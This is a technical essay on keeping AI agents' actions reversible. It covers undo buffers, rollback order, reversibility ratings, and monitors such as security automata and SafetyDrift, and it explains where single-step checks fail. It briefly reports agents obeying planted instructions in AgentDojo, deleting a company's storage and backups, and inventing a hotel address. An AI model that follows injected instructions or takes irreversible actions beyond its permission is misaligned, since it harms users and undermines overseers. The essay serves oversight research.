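An agent can plan around such deadlines only if it knows them. *Can You Undo It?* points out that the usual descriptions of an agent's tools have no field for how long an undo remains available. Waghmare and Sufi's own registry has an optional field for this, but they did not test what happens when the time to undo an action runs out.

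Windows for reversal that close through use are harder to plan for. The first new write may come within a second on a busy site and never on an idle one, so a rehearsal at a quiet hour can make a reversal look easier than it is. Stopping all writes would keep reversal possible, but for GitHub that would mean rejecting every new comment and commit.

*Upgrading GitHub.com to MySQL 8.0* (GitHub, 2023) describes how GitHub kept a later change reversible while moving more than 1,200 database servers to a new version. It kept servers running the old version on standby and copied every write on the new primary back to them. If the upgrade went wrong, GitHub could return to the old version without losing anything users had written since. It removed the old servers only after at least one full day of traffic.

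MySQL doesn't officially support copying data from a newer version to an older one. On a few clusters, where programs connected in many different ways, the copying broke within hours. Those clusters could then no longer safely return to the older version, though none of them turned out to need to.

MongoDB, another database system, has limited the same undo, first by size and then by time. When an old primary rejoins after a failover, MongoDB automatically reverts the writes that never reached the other servers. By default it saves them in files for administrators to examine, but these files leave out deletions, according to MongoDB's *replica set rollbacks*. Before version 4.0, MongoDB needed manual help to revert more than 300 megabytes. Since then it has had a default time limit of 24 hours.

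That limit applies to the history the old primary recorded after the two sides diverged, rather than to the total time elapsed. A server that took stray writes for ten seconds and was then switched off for a week would still be within it.

### When undo records no longer fit

Oracle's database lets administrators set a minimum time for keeping undo records. According to O'Reilly's *Automatic Undo Management Improvements in Release 2*, when the space for these records is full, the database by default may overwrite records that have not reached that age so that new work can continue. Administrators can instead turn on a "retention guarantee", which protects the records until their time is up, but new operations may then fail for lack of space.

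Few AI agents face this choice yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. The enclawed framework, which adds security controls to the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, does offer rollback.

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a memory buffer that stores an inverse for every reversible action the agent takes. By default, the buffer can use up to half of the machine's memory. If a new record does not fit, the framework deletes the oldest records until it does, and treats the actions they could undo as committed. Unlike systems that hold back effects until someone approves them, the framework lets actions take effect right away, so deleting a record removes only the stored way to undo its action.

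The oldest record holds the undo that would run last. Once it is deleted, the buffer can't restore the starting state, even if hundreds of later undos remain. Deleting the oldest record first is still reasonable, because people usually want to undo a recent change, and the remaining records lead back to a real earlier state without a gap. Deleting the largest record first would free space faster but could leave a gap in the middle.

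How long an undo record lasts depends on how much undo data the agent's later actions require. Suppose the buffer holds 8,000 megabytes and the agent has made 100 small edits, each with a 1-megabyte undo record. It then deletes a database, keeping a 7,950-megabyte copy in the buffer so the deletion can be undone. To make room, the framework has to delete the undo records for the first 50 edits, which may have nothing to do with the database. It can log these deletions, but anyone who reads the log will be too late to undo those edits. Asking a person before deleting the oldest records would slow the agent down, but it would let that person decide whether to keep them.

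Metere designed rollback in enclawed to continue when an undo fails. It runs the most recent inverses, newest first, and records any error before moving on, so a single broken inverse cannot block the rest. This works well for unrelated steps. If an agent has wrongly edited three separate files and one cannot be restored, the other two should still be restored.

Continuing a rollback after one undo fails can do damage when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent creates a folder and then moves a user's only copies of some files into it. The rollback should move the files out and then delete the folder. If moving them out fails and the rollback continues, it may delete the folder with the files still inside. Stopping at the failure would save the files, but it would also leave every earlier mistake in place, including unrelated ones. If a step cannot be undone, a more careful rollback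 would also keep the steps it depended on, here the creation of the folder, and undo the rest. That requires a record of which steps depend on which, and a chronological list does not include one.

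## Rating AI agents' actions for reversibility one at a time

An undo log helps only after an agent has made a mistake. Some researchers therefore rate each action before the agent takes it, so that the agent can go ahead with reversible actions but has to stop or ask before the others. How well this protects a whole run depends on how the designers use the ratings of individual steps to judge the whole sequence. Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

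### Five classes, R0 to R4

The recovery experiments with files, Git and SQLite in *Can You Undo It?* tested claims from a larger rating scheme. Waghmare and Sufi sort 536 tools that agents can use into five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | View staged changes in Git | Act |
| R1 | Someone can restore the old state exactly | Make a Git commit | Act, then notify |
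| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Unstage files in Git | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can take it back | Run a command that writes to a database | Never act alone |

A call is rated R1 only if a full record of the old state exists, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. Calls to unknown tools count as R4.

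Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (repeating the call has no further effect) or open-world (it deals with outside systems). As *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out, the specification calls these labels advisory. None of them can specify a compensating action. Waghmare and Sufi could compare the labels with their own classes for 481 tools, and found disagreements for 118.

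Labels like these take little compute to check, because a program can look up a tool's class without calling a language model. Most tools also need no approval, since 333 of the 536 are R0. Anyone can read the rule behind a refusal and dispute it. Labels also catch plainly irreversible acts. The agent that deleted PocketOS's storage volume, including its backups, used a single call, which a gate could have blocked without information about the rest of the run.

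A single action correctly rated "irreversible" is enough to rule out a return to the start, but a correct rating of "reversible" guarantees a way back only if the other conditions of the chain argument also hold.

Getting the labels right is hard. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Seventy-five ratings matched the original class, 67 were higher and six were lower. These counts don't measure accuracy, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and gave 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. But the sample included all 31 tools classed as R1 in the registry, and Sufi gave that class to only two tools. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could carry out the recovery.

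Some tools may have no single correct reversibility class. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, restoring the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

The classes take almost no account of sequences. An approved budget for R2 actions could limit a sequence, since $100 would cover five cancellations at $20 each and stop the sixth, but Waghmare and Sufi set no such budget when they applied their policy to recorded runs. Their session guard takes account of what an agent has read earlier, but the advice for R1 actions is still to act and then notify, whether the step is the first or the hundredth.

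### POLAR: scoring a sequence by its weakest step

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does score a sequence. For each area of work, a person writes a table of rules listing how an agent could undo each tool's effects. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1 for that person's confidence in it.

| What the table lists for a tool | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool is its exact inverse | w |
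| It can reverse its own effect while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an outside effect, such as an email | 0 |

Each kind of residue, such as a cancellation fee, has a fixed loss. Before the agent changes any data, POLAR goes through the proposed calls from last to first and builds a sequence of undos. The sequence's score is the lowest score of any step in it. If that score is below 0.80, or if any call has no undo, POLAR blocks the calls and sends a fixed refusal in place of the agent's message. It does this without a language model and records which step caused the refusal.

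Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, with six models, most of them small. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The reward reflects success at the task:

| Domain | Models that did better with POLAR | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

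The reward rose in 8 of 18 combinations. The single retail gain disappeared in a comparison limited to pairs of runs that had both finished without an error. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request. It blocked them because of their outside effects. With the model gpt-oss-120B, the average retail reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

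Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding undos. The airline table lists no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues switched off every other kind of undo, POLAR refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Weak agents may do better because a strict gate blocks many of their wrong changes. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the tests don't measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

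POLAR checks the conditions in the current state. It does not test the undos by running them or simulate the state that the proposed calls would leave behind. Suppose its table listed dropping a key through the letter slot as reversible while the door is unlocked. An agent outside an unlocked door then proposes two calls together, locking the door and dropping the key. Both could pass because the door is still unlocked when POLAR checks them, and the agent would lock itself out. If the agent proposed the calls one at a time, the door would already be locked at the second check.

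### What a minimum leaves out

If every score were 0 or 1, the right way to combine them would be to take the minimum, because a run can be undone only if every step can be undone. For scores between 0 and 1, the right method depends on what they measure.

| What the rating measures | How to combine it over a run |
|---|---|
| Whether an undo exists | Every step must have one |
| The chance that the undo works | Multiply, if the chances are independent |
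| What the undo costs | Add |
| The deadline for the undo | Take the earliest, if undoing takes no time |

Suppose each of 100 undos works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, while the lowest individual chance is still 99%. If the undos are not independent, the chance that all of them work can be higher, but it can never exceed the lowest individual chance.

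POLAR's scores mix a person's confidence in a table entry with the size of a loss, so they are not probabilities, and multiplying them would not give the chance of a successful rollback. The 979 sequences that POLAR approved had only four different scores (1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81), so in practice the scores work more like labels than measurements.

Kang and colleagues also sum the losses over the steps, but POLAR uses the total only to choose between undo sequences that have already passed the 0.80 threshold, and it sets no limit on the total. The total covers only the calls that the agent is proposing, so an agent that makes 50 bookings one at a time, each with a small cancellation fee, gets a separate score for each booking.

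The risk of an irreversible mistake accumulates over many steps. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, uses *goal loss* for an action that leaves the agent unable to reach a goal it could reach before. Retrying a failed step repeats the risk. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success and a 1% chance of goal loss, and otherwise changes nothing. The agent has about a 98% chance (50/51) of getting through one step, but only about a 14% chance of getting through 100. Wang shows that this kind of risk can limit how well an agent can do a task. If every route to the goal carries the risk repeatedly, more attempts may not help.

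### Undoing from the first conflict onwards

Zhai and colleagues, in *Revisable by Design*, label actions for a different purpose, which is to determine how much an agent has to undo when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. They call an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, like a search. They call writing a draft reversible, sending a proposal compensable, and making a payment irreversible.

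Their main proposition is that the labels limit how well *any* method can adapt. If the new instruction conflicts with a compensable action, someone has to bear the burden of compensating for it. If it conflicts with an irreversible one, the agent can't fully satisfy the instruction. They summarise a task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible, and expect adapting to be harder when that share is lower. The share doesn't reflect the order of the steps. If two agents have the same tools, one that pays for a venue at the end of its run can adapt easily until then, while one that pays at the beginning can't.

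Their procedure finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes the run from that action onward and plans again. They prove that this is the best rollback point under a few assumptions. Undoing more steps must never reduce the compensation required or the amount of wasted work, and only the compensable and irreversible actions in the early part of a run may affect whether that part fits the new instruction.

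That second assumption fails when an agent locks the front door and drops the key. Fixed labels could count both actions as reversible. If the user then asks for a coat from inside, the agent can't get in to fetch it, even though the labels imply that it can adapt with almost no effort.

For their benchmark, StreamBench, Zhai and colleagues used simulated tools and three tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. In one run the agent had just sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The procedure kept eight steps of research and drafting and compensated only for the proposal. These are the averages with the language model DeepSeek-V3, with another language model judging quality:

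| Response to the change | Quality, 1 to 5 | Discarded steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Undo from the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Accept it but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

The procedure nearly matched the quality of a full restart and discarded far fewer steps. It did not save computation, because it used about 17% more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, compared with 2.48 for a restart and 2.08 for ignoring the change.

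The evidence for the proposition about labels is also weaker than it looks. As the share of idempotent and reversible tools fell from 100% to 25%, the procedure's quality fell from 3.70 to 2.92. But quality fell from 3.89 to 3.36 even with an agent that knew about the change from the start and had nothing to undo, so the tasks probably became harder.

### Deleting the folder before the file

The oldest-first order in Zhai and colleagues' printed procedure already goes wrong with two steps:

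```
forward:        create folder, create file in it
printed order:  delete folder, delete file
reverse order:  delete file, delete folder
```

Many tools refuse to delete a folder that still has something in it. In the printed order, such a tool fails to delete the folder, the agent then deletes the file, and an empty folder remains. With a tool that also deletes a folder's contents, the result would be right, but only because the first undo would delete both the folder and the file, leaving nothing for the second to delete.

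The paper's appendices don't correct the order. They report simulations in which the user's change came later or several times in a run. Rollbacks were longer in these simulations, but the researchers measured them by counting discarded steps and compensations and didn't measure whether the old state came back.

The mistake may exist only in the printed version, and it is easy to fix. The documentation for Restate, a platform for running agents and other programs reliably, includes sample code for a travel-booking agent that goes through its list of compensations in reverse order.

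### Counting the options an agent has lost

Work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, dealt with small losses in a different way. If the reward mentions only the task, an agent may walk into a vase because that is the shortest path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty at every step:

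total reward = task reward − β × (difference from a baseline state)

The number β sets how much the penalty matters. An older way to measure the difference was to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. *Relative reachability* asks how many states the agent can no longer reach:

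difference = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. If there are 1,000 states and an action makes ten of them unreachable, the average difference is 0.01.

In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Whichever way it pushed the box, it could not restore the exact starting position, so the older measure did not stop it from pushing the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck permanently. Relative reachability led the agent to push the box somewhere it could still be moved.

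The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have done |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither happened in the tests |

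Krakovna and colleagues recommend a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase may not break until later, so they also compare what would happen with and without the action if the agent did nothing afterwards.

The method was tested only in very small grid worlds. The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical in larger worlds. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so the method would not penalise an agent for spilling coffee in the car.

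### Losing half the options one percent at a time

The stepwise baseline moves with the agent. Suppose a gate allows any step that loses at most 1% of the options still open. After 69 allowed steps, the agent can have lost half of its original options, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

Krakovna and colleagues don't use a gate like this. They subtract the penalty from the reward at every step, so the losses add up:

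0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + … + 0.01 × 0.99⁶⁸ = 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5

If the world stays the same while the agent does nothing, the baseline for each step is the state just before it. If options also only disappear, the losses at each step add up to the total loss since the start. With a moving baseline, a limit on each step therefore doesn't detect drift, but the sum of the losses still includes it.

Under the simple version of this measure, a fully reversible step loses nothing, because the agent can undo it and then reach any state it could have reached before. The drift comes from almost reversible steps that a check with some tolerance allows.

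Even when the penalties are summed, the agent may accept the drift. If β is 10, the penalty for each step is at most 0.1, and an agent that earns more reward than that per step has no reason to stop. Many learning methods also give less weight to later rewards and penalties. With a discount of 1% per step, the 69 losses add up to about 0.38 instead of 0.5. To keep at least half of its options, the agent needs a limit on the total loss.

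Later research extended the measure from states to goals. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses it to define safe actions for agents that people can correct or switch off. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight β with one that adjusts during use. This is meant to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations, but the number of violations can still grow with the length of the run.

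*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people it works for. An agent that deletes a shared document but keeps a private copy has lost nothing, although its user can no longer open the document.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

A hand-written table like POLAR's takes work for every new set of tools. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for an agent to learn from experience which actions are reversible. The method trains a program on pairs of events from recorded runs to predict which came first. If one event always comes before the other, as with a whole glass and a broken one, the change between them is probably irreversible. If the program can't predict the order, the change probably happens in both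 directions. Nobody has to label the examples, and the agent doesn't need a model of physics, which Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* says agents usually lack.

If an agent always switches a lamp on and never switches it off, the method can rate switching it on as irreversible, even though the agent could switch it off. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also criticises the fixed time window from which the method takes its pairs, because undoing an action may take longer than the window. Another criticism is that the method applies the same threshold to every action, whatever the situation.

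*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a program to recognise states that the agent can't leave without assistance. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to learn without anyone resetting their surroundings, includes reversibility as one of its dimensions.

*Learning to Undo* replaces the guess about order with a count of how often the agent actually returned to the previous state within K steps. This count is evidence that an undo works, which neither a label nor POLAR's table provides. But it is made separately for each action, so being able to undo every action within K steps doesn't guarantee that the agent can get back to the start within K steps.

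## Why checks on single steps miss properties of a whole run

A company lets its AI agent read a confidential sales file because reading changes nothing, and send emails because most are harmless. If the agent reads the file and then emails a customer that sales came to 4.2 million, it has disclosed a confidential figure and cannot take it back. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give the same example with a database in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, and point out that inspecting either step alone does not reveal the leak.

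Checking the text of the email helps only sometimes. A filter can look for things like ID numbers, but the same sentence about 4.2 million would be harmless if the figure came from a press release.

### Why a check on single calls must allow the pair

Suppose a check takes one call as its input and always gives the same answer for the same call. Write f(call) for that answer.

```
run 1:  read              f(read) = allow
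run 2:  send              f(send) = allow
run 3:  read, then send   f(read) = allow,  f(send) = allow
```

In run 3 the check gets the same two inputs as before, so it must return the same two results. It can stop run 3 only by forbidding all reads of the file or all emails with that text. More generally, a check that allows each call in a set also allows every sequence of those calls, in any order and with any number of repeats.

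A check that decides at random does little better. The probability that it allows both steps is the probability that it allows the read times the probability that it allows the email. To stop 90% of such pairs, it would have to refuse at least 68% of the reads or at least 68% of the emails, including harmless ones.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, the step it proposes and the state of the organisation. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the steps so far, so it checks each step on its own.

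### One remembered bit

The repair is to remember whether the agent has read the file. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), uses nearly the same rule, "no Send after FileRead", to introduce *security automata*:

| Memory | Agent reads a file | Agent sends a message | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Allow, and change the memory to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
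| File read | Allow | Stop the agent | Allow |

A security automaton has a set of memory states, one or more of which are initial, a set of possible inputs, and a transition function. Here the inputs are the agent's steps, and the transition function gives the memory states that can follow each memory state after each step. Before the agent takes a step, a monitor feeds that step to the automaton. If the transition function allows at least one next state, the agent takes the step and the memory is updated accordingly. Otherwise, the monitor stops the agent.

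The automaton can have infinitely many memory states, so it can store a number, not just a bit. For example, a monitor that keeps a running total of cancellation fees could stop an agent that makes 50 bookings one at a time, each with a small fee.

The written rule shows how much the monitor has to remember. The monitor must distinguish two histories exactly when the rule allows some continuation after one but forbids it after the other. For the rule about reading and sending, it only has to remember whether a file has been read, which takes one bit.

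The rule is stricter than its purpose requires. For example, an agent that has read the lunch menu can no longer send a birthday greeting. Schneider notes that a stricter rule still prevents the harm but may also forbid harmless runs.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider also proves that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch the steps of a run and stop the run. A violation of a safety property always shows within some finite number of steps from the start of the run.

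Strictly speaking, a monitor that sees only one run cannot check the property "the agent never discloses the file". Whether an email discloses the file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, so checking this requires comparing several possible runs. If the agent would have written "4.2 million" whatever the file contained, the email discloses nothing about the file. The rule "no Send after FileRead" prevents disclosure, but it also blocks emails that would disclose nothing.

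A monitor cannot enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can stop a program, but time keeps passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Reversal windows raise the same difficulty. If an agent has made a booking that it can cancel until noon, stopping the agent at 11:59 does not prevent the booking from becoming final. The monitor would have to refuse the booking or cancel it before noon.

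### A way back concerns possible futures

The rule about reading and sending depends on what the agent has done. A record of its past steps is not enough to determine whether the agent can get back to the start, because that depends on what it could do next.

*Computation tree logic*, or CTL, is a notation for claims about possible futures. It treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing can happen. In CTL, the claim that a return to the start is always possible is

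**AG EF start**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | On every run from here |
| G | at every moment, |
| E | there is some continuation |
| F | that sooner or later reaches |
| start | the initial state |

Farzan (2020) explains the same formula in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, using a box for G and a diamond for F. By the theorem of Daum and colleagues described in the first section, the formula holds exactly when every action is reversible in every reachable state where it applies.

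The letter E means only that *some* continuation leads back. If actions have uncertain outcomes, this is weak reversibility, and the agent may need luck to return.

### Why no condition on single runs expresses it

A condition on single runs divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system passes if all its runs are acceptable. Suppose some such condition were equivalent to AG EF start.

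A person outside a door can lock it, unlock it or leave it as it is. The door starts unlocked, and there is always a way back to that state, so every run passes a check on single steps. That includes the run in which the person locks the door and never unlocks it.

Suppose the key wears down so that it still locks the door but no longer unlocks it. Every remaining run was possible before, so every one is still acceptable, and the system still meets the condition. But once the person locks the door, the system cannot return to the start, so the condition cannot mean the same as AG EF start.

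Schneider observes that ruling out runs never breaks a safety property. The same is true of any condition that each run meets or fails on its own. But ruling out runs can break AG EF start, the property that the start can be reached from every reachable state, because the removed runs may have been the only ways back.

Even a list of all possible runs may not be enough if it leaves out part of the state. In *Emergency kit for CTL*, Laroussinie (2025) proves this with two small systems that have the same recorded runs, although only one has a dead end.

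Suppose guests at one hotel wear their room keys on wristbands, while guests at another carry key cards and are locked out if they leave the room without them. Each hotel's log records only whether a guest is in the room or in the corridor. A guest with a key may also stay in the corridor indefinitely, so any log from one hotel could have come from the other, and a log can't show whether guests can be locked out.

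### Checking for a way back with a model

*Proving Possibility Properties* (Lamport, 1998) shows that a record of runs leaves out which actions remain available. Linear-time temporal logic, which describes runs one at a time, has no single formula that means "P is always possible" for every system. But one can write such a formula for any particular system by including the system's specification, which defines the actions that remain available. The formula requires that every opening stretch of a run has a continuation that obeys the specification and at some point makes P true.

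In Lamport's example, two numbers, x and y, both start at 0. Each step changes x by 1 or, if x is 0, changes y by 1. Lamport proves that y can always become 17 by showing that, from any state, bringing x to 0 and then moving y towards 17 will work. The same strategy with 0 in place of 17 leads back to the start, so it can undo the steps that led to any reachable state.

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the ways back. Laroussinie describes the standard procedure. The program marks the start, then marks every state from which one action leads to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. Here is the result for the front door in the first section, if the start is an unlocked door with the key in hand:

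| State | Marked in round | Next action on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked, key in hand | 0 | None needed |
| Locked, key in hand | 1 | Unlock the door |
| Unlocked, key on the mat | 1 | Open the door and pick up the key |
| Locked, key on the mat | Never | None |

The person can reach the last state, and no path leads from there back to the start, so AG EF start is false. The time needed to check this formula grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so 30 facts give more than a billion.

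A per-step check works if it uses the marks to block any action that leads to an unmarked state. This check allows dropping the key while the door is unlocked but not while it is locked. It never blocks an existing way back, because every state along a way back is also marked.

So a check on single steps can keep a run reversible, but only if it uses the current state and a correct model of the remaining actions. The model has to include undo options that expire and changes made by other people, both of which the table above leaves out.

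### Replaying recorded runs with a session guard

*Can You Undo It?* reports a test of a guard that, like Schneider's, has a memory. Once a session has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's *session guard* classifies every call that can send data outside as R4, their irreversible class, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. In this test the list was empty.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the guard to 2,158 runs that others had recorded, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a test of how agents handle planted instructions. In 1,209 runs the agent did ordinary tasks. In the other 949 it encountered planted instructions, and in 47 of those runs it carried out their harmful goal. In 29 of those 47, Waghmare and Sufi could tie the harm to a particular action.

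| Rule | Harmful actions for which it would ask approval | Approval requests in the ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 of 29 | 1,911 |

The guard covered 11 more harmful actions than the rule about writes did. In the ordinary runs, it made only a net nine more approval requests, with 13 more in tasks with the messaging app Slack and four fewer in office tasks.

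All 11 additional actions were in the Slack tasks, and all depended on how Waghmare and Sufi classed web visits. Visiting a page reads its content but also sends a request to an outside server. When they counted visits as ordinary reads, the advantage disappeared.

The last row of the table suggests that the memory contributed little. An earlier version of the rules treated every web visit as irreversible, whatever the agent had done before. That version covered the same 29 actions and made only seven more requests than the guard.

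Nobody answered the requests in this replay, so it does not show how much harm the guard would have prevented. A reviewer might have approved some of the harmful actions. Kaptein and colleagues warn that people under time pressure may approve requests without checking them carefully, and that the run may already contain a violation by the time someone reviews it.

### SafetyDrift: predicting a violation from the run so far

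An agent can also drift into a leak when nobody is trying to cause one. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, try to predict such leaks a few steps ahead. Their monitor keeps three entries:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on five levels from none to credentials;
- the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on four levels from read-only to network access;
- how reversible its actions are, on three levels.

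That makes 60 combinations, and 12 rules sort them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action together count as a violation.

The entries for data and tools can only rise. Dhodapkar and Pishori describe the reversibility entry as covering all the agent's actions so far, but in their formula each new action overwrites it. If an agent permanently deleted a file, then reading a public page would reset the entry to fully reversible.

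They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs. They used 285 of these to estimate the chance of moving from each risk level to each other level in one step. They treated a run as a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of one-step chances, multiplying five copies of P together (P⁵) gives the chances after five steps.

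An agent at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps. In communication tasks the chance was 85%, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from every level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each type of task and steps in when the chance passes a threshold. On the 72 remaining runs it did far better than a language model that judged each step:

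| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model, with the three most recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and each check took under a hundredth of a millisecond.

But the type of task alone may explain nearly all of this. Among the 357 runs, all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with six of the 157 others. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have done about as well as SafetyDrift. It would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

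The comparison with the language model also favored the monitor, because the violation labels depended on the same 12 rules that the monitor uses, while the language model had to apply its own definition of a violation. The labels also depended on which tools an agent used, not on what it wrote, so an agent that removed private details before sending an email could still count as having leaked them.

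Dhodapkar and Pishori also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. This follows from the model's design, in which risk levels never fall and always have some chance of rising. They note that real tasks end, so the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps matters more.

A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption that the next risk level depends only on the current one. Adding the previous level raised the accuracy of predicting the next level from 75% to 82%, and adding the level before that raised it to 84%. The five levels therefore leave out something relevant about the past, although a monitor that also used the previous level did no better at catching violations.

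### Judging a run before it ends

A monitor has to judge a run before its outcome is settled, which is harder than judging a finished run. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, in which agents make dangerous mistakes without any attacker. In one run, a search for a hotel's address fails and the agent makes one up.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, scored 80 out of 100 at telling safe runs from unsafe ones when it saw whole runs. It scored 64 when the unsafe runs stopped right after the first risky action. Missed dangers and false alarms both lower the score. The mix of safe and unsafe runs differed between the two tests, so the gap is only approximate.

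Even when given whole runs, every model scored below 38 at locating the risky steps and naming the exact type of mistake, while trained people scored 73. Wang and colleagues tested only recorded runs, so their results do not show whether a monitor could have prevented the mistakes.

### Recording more of the past in the state

In principle, adding the full list of past steps to the state turns any rule about the history into a rule about the current state, which a check can apply one step at a time. For example, "No Send after FileRead" becomes "do not send while 'file read' is true". Whether a property belongs to the state or to the history therefore depends on how someone describes the state.

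Knowing what to record is difficult. Schneider points out that the rule works only if "Send" covers every way of sending a message, and some of those may be hard to find. The result of the session guard replay, for example, depended on whether web visits were counted.

The record may also have to cover more than one agent. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a bank must keep its advisers' information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, and a separate record for each would not show the problem.

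Recording everything avoids having to choose what to record, but a person or program must then work out which entries matter. The language model in the SafetyDrift test flagged more safe runs when it also received the three most recent actions.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe how restrictions get lost as agents summarise their work and hand it on. An instruction not to delete anything outside one folder can turn into "clean up irrelevant files". They propose keeping an explicit record of the active rules, each agent's permissions, labels on sensitive data and the remaining budgets. The system would check every critical action against the latest version.

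The guarantee assumes that every critical action goes through the check, that each rule has a reliable test, and that the system can predict what an action will do. If the prediction is uncertain, the system should ask someone or try the action in isolation first. People still have to decide which rules and labels go into the record.

Adding information to the state also changes which steps count as reversible. If the state includes "has read the file", reading the file is irreversible, because no later action can make that false. If the state includes a full log, no step is reversible, because the log only grows, and AG EF start is false for any agent that does anything. The formula is useful only if "start" covers every state in which the files, bookings and other things people want back are as they were, whatever the log contains.

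## Compensating transactions, from databases to AI agents

When a monitor stops an agent partway through a task, the actions the agent has already taken remain in effect. If the agent has charged a customer but not yet ordered the goods, stopping there may be worse than finishing or never starting. Database designers have long dealt with this problem, because crashes and power cuts also stop programs halfway.

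### Transactions, commit and rollback

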